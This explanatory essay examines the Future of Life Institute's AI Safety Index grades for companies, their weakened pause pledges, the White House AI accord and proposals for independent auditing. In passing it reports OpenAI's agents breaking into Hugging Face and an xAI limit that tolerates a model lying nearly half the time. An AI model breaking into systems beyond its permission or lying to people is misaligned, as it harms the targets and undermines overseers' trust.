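Twice a year the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, publishes grades for AI companies. Its staff collect public documents, news reports and answers to a company survey. Independent experts then grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety (its plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities). The experts decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute averages their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

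The table combines the July 2025 (six reviewers), December 2025 (eight) and July 2026 (seven) editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
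| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Small changes in these averages mean little. OpenAI lost the plus from its grade in 2026 because its score fell by 0.03, which could have happened if one reviewer had scored it slightly lower. xAI's score fell much more, after the scandal over Grok's edited photographs. The reviewers saw evidence only up to June 3, 2026, so OpenAI's grade does not account for its agents' later break-in at Hugging Face.

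The institute admits that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also can't easily distinguish a careless company from a secretive one. That biases the grades towards companies that write a lot about safety, whether or not they act on it.

In July 2026 the reviewers reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Anthropic had replaced its commitment with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did. OpenAI had allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival behaved differently. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

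The grades barely reflect this complaint. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in the same edition in which the reviewers condemned its retreat. They thought the new framework was the most detailed in the industry, and apparently gave that detail more weight than the dropped promise.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share its fears. Krueger is one of them. One of the 37 indicators in 2026 was whether a company had endorsed the Statement on Superintelligence, so the institute gave companies credit for agreeing with its own campaign. That indicator could affect the ranking because it helps only companies that agree with the institute, whereas worried reviewers might mark every company down equally.

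The companies seem to care about the grades anyway. Three of seven answered the survey in the summer of 2025, and five of nine did in 2026. xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, did not reply in the year its grade fell sharply.

### Whose customs

Both Chinese companies failed in July 2025, and the institute warned that its method was "rather Western-centric". The method rewarded companies for governing themselves and for publishing how they did it, and both practices are far less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China already regulated generative AI, while the United States and Britain had no such law, so Chinese companies had less reason to write their own rules. A company that obeyed a binding rule could therefore score worse than one that made a voluntary promise.

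For the December edition, the institute gave its reviewers a briefing on Chinese regulation, and Yi Zeng, an AI researcher in Beijing, joined the panel. The reviewers praised China's requirements to label AI-generated content and report incidents, and Z.ai and DeepSeek both rose from F to D. The briefing may have helped both companies, but Z.ai had also agreed to let outside testers publish their results uncensored, which would deserve credit in any country. DeepSeek was back to an F by the following July, even though the reviewers still had the briefing.

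The 2026 recommendations to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek describe relying entirely on government guidance as "complete passivity". This is a fair warning if governments don't understand the risks, but it also implies a view about who should set the rules. An official in Beijing might think it presumptuous for a company to set them, and the Pentagon said much the same about Anthropic.

Neither custom should become the standard just because it is local. People need to know whether the company is checked by someone competent and independent, who could be a regulator or a private auditor. The index could grade the checking and stay neutral about who does it. It would still be reasonable to ask Chinese companies to publish more. Foreigners can't see what those companies report to Beijing, just as they can't see what American companies tell the White House, and a catastrophe might affect them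 too.

The French company Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open models. Its customers can download the models and add whatever safety controls they need. That is a reasonable defence of a model with few safeguards, though a malicious customer can choose to add none. It does not explain well why Mistral has no published safety framework.

### Hiring an auditor by December 31

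On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent committee of directors that receives the reports. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

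The White House set dates in December for its AI accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord does not name the auditors, specify what they must test, set penalties or put any agency in charge. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells AI audits, so she might profit from stricter rules, but her question still needs an answer.

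*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed an answer eight months before the accord. It calls for auditors with secure access to a company's confidential information to check both its claims and its practices. The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can do harm before release, as OpenAI's agents did that July. Its conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, since companies alter their models frequently.

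Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an auditor had to take on trust. The best current practice is level 1. At level 2, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more private information and rely less on what the company says. Nobody can yet perform an audit at level 3 or at level 4, where an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company.

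An accountant can pass a company's books because the company pays well. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it was auditing, and looked the other way when signs of fraud appeared. To prevent this in AI, Brundage and colleagues would require:

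- disclosure of every financial relationship between an auditor and the company it audits;
- standard terms, so that a company can't try several auditors and keep the friendliest;
- a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry, in either direction;
- a body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

They also want a way of paying auditors that makes them less dependent on the companies, but haven't settled on one. Germany's boiler inspectors offer a possible model. After an explosion at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association that both inspected steam boilers and insured them. An insurer that misses a fault has to pay for the accident, so it has a strong reason to look carefully. The same arrangement would work for ordinary AI failures, but no insurer could cover the worst disasters that AI researchers fear.

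In 2026 the institute's reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid their outside testers, and OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. Independent review would not solve everything, because the tests themselves are weak. Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research says in KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from the tests about what a model will do outside them. An honest auditor could therefore approve a model that later misbehaves.

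Few people are qualified to do this work, and many of them have ties that somebody distrusts. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate AI and could expect more work if governments adopted the proposal. AVERI takes donations from employees of AI companies. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked other evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about AI catastrophe. An evaluator may seem too close to both the companies and their opponents. Disclosure would at least let readers judge these ties.

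### Safety-washing

One of the institute's reviewers accused companies of presenting their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Critics call this safety-washing. The more serious version of this charge is that a reputation for responsibility lets a company do work that would alarm people if anyone else did it.

Anthropic is the obvious suspect because it has come first in all three editions in the table. It also built Mythos, and several reviewers thought that it and OpenAI were racing towards recursive self-improvement. It won wide support for refusing the Pentagon over weapons and surveillance. According to the 2026 index, reporters asked Dario Amodei about Claude's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He admitted that he didn't know how the system had been used, but said the use did not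 cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. People who support the company because of its red lines may not realise how much those lines permit.

It is much less clear that Anthropic needed its good reputation to do any of this. xAI has one of the worst reputations in the industry, and it also builds frontier models and sells them to the Pentagon. Reputation probably matters more for recruitment. If Amodei is right that some people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, those practices help it hire the people who build stronger models. A defender of Anthropic would say these recruits would otherwise work for a less careful company, but nobody knows how many would have stayed out of the field.

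Another reply is that outsiders can enforce a visible standard. The reviewers could catch four companies retreating from their pledges because those pledges were public, whereas DeepSeek had no safety framework to check it against. California's SB 53 goes further by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

Critics can hold a company to its own standard only if the standard is definite and the company can't just replace it. The reviewers found that few frameworks set numerical thresholds and that OpenAI's leaders could override their own safety advisers. xAI did set a numerical limit on lying, but it allowed a model to lie nearly half the time. Companies also rewrote their pledges to pause, and the main penalty was a bad review. Visible standards do make it harder for companies to retreat unnoticed, but enforcement would do more.

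### What would make a judgement fair

Allen Buchanan, a philosopher, and Robert Keohane, a political scientist, faced a similar problem with bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for people who never elected them. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), they argue that such a body can have a right to rule without being perfectly just. It needs the continuing consent of democratic governments. It must avoid serious injustice, do about as well as any realistic alternative, and keep to its own stated procedures and goals. It must also give outsiders enough reliable information to check whether it meets these conditions and to dispute its aims.

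These criteria apply most strictly to judges who can force a company to act. The Future of Life Institute can't, so it hardly needs the companies' consent. It publishes its evidence, its method and a frank list of limitations, but it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't see whether the reviewers who campaign against superintelligence grade differently from the rest. The institute could fix this by publishing the grades without names.

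The American government has a much better claim to consent, at least from Americans, but it does badly on information. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House did not plan to publish its framework for vetting new models and would show the details only to companies that might take part. The government's integrity is also in doubt. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to the White House. Tech Policy Press notes that the centre, under its earlier name, had described itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The centre may test models rigorously, but a company that has quarrelled with the president would have reason to worry about the results.

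The auditors hired under the accord will have the consent of six companies and of a president who thinks companies should police themselves. To judge fairly, they would need to publish their standard before they start and hold every company to it. They would also have to disclose who pays them, let a company correct factual errors but not rewrite the conclusions, and publish enough for customers and foreign governments to challenge the result. The accord requires none of this, though the companies could agree to it when they meet to set common standards.

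A published standard also protects the company being judged by letting it respond. Mistral received the lowest grade in the index, but it could read the case against it and tell a reporter why it disagreed. The Commerce Department's undisclosed order against Fable 5 did not offer that protection.
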